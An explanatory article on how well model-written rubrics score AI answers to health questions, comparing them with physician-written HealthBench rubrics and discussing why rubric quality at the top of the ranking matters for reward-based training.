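Suppose a physician's rubric for the paracetamol question requires the dose, the daily limit, the warning about cold remedies, a question about liver disease and advice on when to see a doctor. A model's rubric requires the dose, the limit, the warning and a suggestion to rest. The original answer has only the dose, the limit and the warning. An edit that makes the answer fail the model's rubric removes all three, so the answer no longer meets any of the physician's requirements either, and $Q^{-} = 1$. An edit that makes the original answer pass the model's rubric adds "get some rest", which meets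 none of the physician's remaining requirements, so $Q^{+} = 0$.

The experiment used 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of seven themes, with their physician-written rubrics. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote another rubric for every question, working from the question alone. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the questions and edited its own answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every version of each answer three times, and the majority verdict was final.

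| Edit to the answer | Change measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fail every physician-written criterion | Model-written rubrics | Lost 40–65% of the criteria met |
| Fail every model-written criterion | Physician-written rubrics | Lost 55–70% of the criteria met |
| Pass every model-written criterion | Physician-written rubrics | Gained 11% of the unmet criteria with Opus 5's rubrics, no significant gain with the others |
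| Pass every physician-written criterion | Model-written rubrics | Significant gain only on Qwen's rubrics |

The gain of 11 percent is small. An answer that met 14 of 20 physician-written criteria would gain two thirds of one criterion on average. Opus 5's rubrics produced a significantly larger gain than Qwen's, but their advantage over DeepSeek's could be due to chance. Skalnes and colleagues also found the contrast between damage and improvement with most of the other models they used to answer the questions, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

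Common ways of evaluating rubrics did not reveal this contrast. Skalnes and colleagues tried four measures, including the similarity of the criteria to the physicians' and the correlation between the two sets of scores. All three generators scored between 0.3 and 0.75, where 1 is best. Qwen's rubrics looked moderately good on these measures, yet answers edited to satisfy them did not improve under the physicians' rubrics.

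### Why damage carried over and improvement did not

Skalnes and colleagues suggest that the model-written criteria an answer already meets are closer to physician-written criteria than the ones it fails. They had a language model rate how similar each model-written criterion was to the closest physician-written one, from 0 to 9. The average was about 4.5 for criteria the original answer met and 3.5 for those it failed.

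Editing for one criterion at a time gave stronger evidence. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited an answer to meet a model-written criterion that the answer had failed, at least one physician-written criterion improved in only 13 to 18 percent of cases. When the model edited an answer to fail a criterion that the answer had met, at least one physician-written criterion got worse in 43 to 53 percent. The physicians' own rubrics showed the same pattern, in that making an answer fail one criterion often made it fail another, but making it meet a new one led it to meet another only 29 percent of the time.

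This overlap probably exists because GPT-5.6 Terra and the models that wrote the rubrics all worked from the same question and produced the same obvious points. The physician-written criteria that the answer failed were often points that no model had produced. *RubricBench* (2026) supports this explanation. Its judges chose the human-preferred response about 26 percentage points more often with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones, and the gap was similar for weak and strong judges.

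The size of the edits could also explain part of the contrast. Making an answer fail every model-written criterion changed 339 words on average, compared with 78 for making it pass them all. The failing answers had lost more than half their text, which almost any rubric would penalise, and Skalnes and colleagues report no control edits of similar length.

Length probably doesn't fully explain the contrast, because the edits for single criteria shortened the answers by only 8 percent and still showed it. But even those edits changed about twice as many words when they damaged an answer as when they improved it. Damage may also naturally affect more criteria than improvement does. For example, deleting a paragraph about dosing can violate five criteria at once, while adding a sentence about liver disease satisfies one. Two excellent rubrics with different criteria could therefore show some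 of the same contrast.

The measured gain might also be too low. Skalnes and colleagues do not report how often the improved answers passed every criterion they were meant to pass. The edits also made answers 23 to 46 percent longer, which could have violated criteria about brevity, and $Q^{+}$ subtracts any such losses from the gains. Checking the edited answers against the target rubric would show how many passed, and reporting gains and losses separately would show how much the losses lowered $Q^{+}$.

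### Why training depends on the best answers

The difference between good and excellent matters most when developers use a rubric to train a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a standard result about this kind of training. A model that originally gave answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ ends up giving it with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

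where $s(y)$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ determines how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The score is in the exponent, so the highest-scoring answers dominate.

To measure the effect of scoring errors, Zhang and colleagues express both the true quality and the score as positions between 0 and 1 in a ranking of the original model's answers. If $q(s)$ is the true quality of the answer with score $s$, they prove that the average quality after training is

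$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(s)\, e^{s/\beta}\, ds}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

For $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of scores gets 63 percent of the weight, and the whole bottom half gets less than 1 percent. If the rubric ranks every answer correctly, the trained model's answers average 0.90. Reversing the order of the worse half leaves the average at 0.90, but reversing the order of the better half lowers it to 0.60.

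Planted defects are still relevant to training. In both examples, the rubric scores every answer in the better half above every answer in the worse half. A rubric that misses serious defects may not do this, so a rubric for training has to keep bad answers from getting top scores as well as rank the good ones.

Zhang and colleagues then tested rubrics in practice. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each task and revised it after comparing pairs of answers, adding criteria that distinguished them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the "good" pairs, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the "great" pairs, and several strong models wrote the varied great pairs. In one medical case, two great answers were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer recommend urgent imaging, which only one of them did.

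The table shows how often each version of the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference between two answers by a weak model (Qwen3-8B-Base) or between two by a stronger one (Qwen3-8B). The last two columns show how the weak model did on health questions after training with the rubrics. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won against Qwen3-8B.

| Pairs used to revise the rubric | Accuracy, weak answers | Accuracy, strong answers | Win rate | HealthBench score |
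|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four varied great pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Every version was 20 to 26 points less accurate on strong answers than on weak ones. Ties counted as errors, and strong answers probably tied more often. GPT-4.1's own preferences may also have been less stable when both answers were good.

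A developer who tested only on weak answers could have chosen the wrong rubric. The rubric revised with one good pair did slightly better on weak answers than the one revised with one great pair, though the difference is small enough to be chance, and training with it produced a worse model. Accuracy on strong answers did not predict the training results perfectly either. The rubric revised with four varied pairs produced the best model but was slightly less accurate on strong answers than the one revised with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

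GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates, so the win rates partly measure how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose this set-up to isolate the effect of revising the rubrics. The HealthBench scores are more independent because they use physicians' criteria, and they were also higher for models trained on rubrics revised with great answers. When training ran for longer, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, soon peaked and then got worse. Models trained on rubrics revised with several varied pairs declined much later.

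### Matching the contrast to the use

Detecting damage is useful in its own right. A hospital that changes its chatbot's instructions needs to know whether the answers have become worse, even if it doesn't need to rank the leading models. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that model-written rubrics are mainly useful for this kind of monitoring, at least for GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to health questions. The best rubric may also depend on the use. DeepSeek's rubrics detected damage significantly better than Opus 5's, by about 10 points, but only Opus 5's produced a significant gain when used as a target for improvement.

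Answers used to test monitoring should contain the kind of damage that a change to the chatbot might cause. Using answers that fail every criterion is like comparing severe cases with healthy people. Suppose an update makes the chatbot drop the warning about cold remedies from one answer in twenty. If each omission lowers an answer's score by three points, the average score falls by only 0.15 out of 10, which is easy to miss. The drop is easier to see in the share of answers that meet the warning criterion, which falls from 100 to 95 percent. A tester can simulate this by removing the warning from 5 percent of a large set of answers and checking whether the monitoring system raises an alarm.

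A rubric used to choose between two leading models needs to be tested on answers from models of similar quality, with experts deciding which answer in each pair is better. The choice also requires many answers, because at pass rates of about 65 percent, a 1.8-point difference between two models becomes statistically significant only with about 5,400 independent tasks per model, though fewer may be enough if both models answer the same tasks.

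Testers can still create pairs of good and better answers by editing, provided they start from an excellent answer. An expert could take the paracetamol answer that asks about liver disease and remove only that question. The shorter answer is still sound, so the pair tests whether the rubric rewards asking the question. For training, the excellent answers should be at least as good as the model's current best, and testers need to replace them as the model improves.
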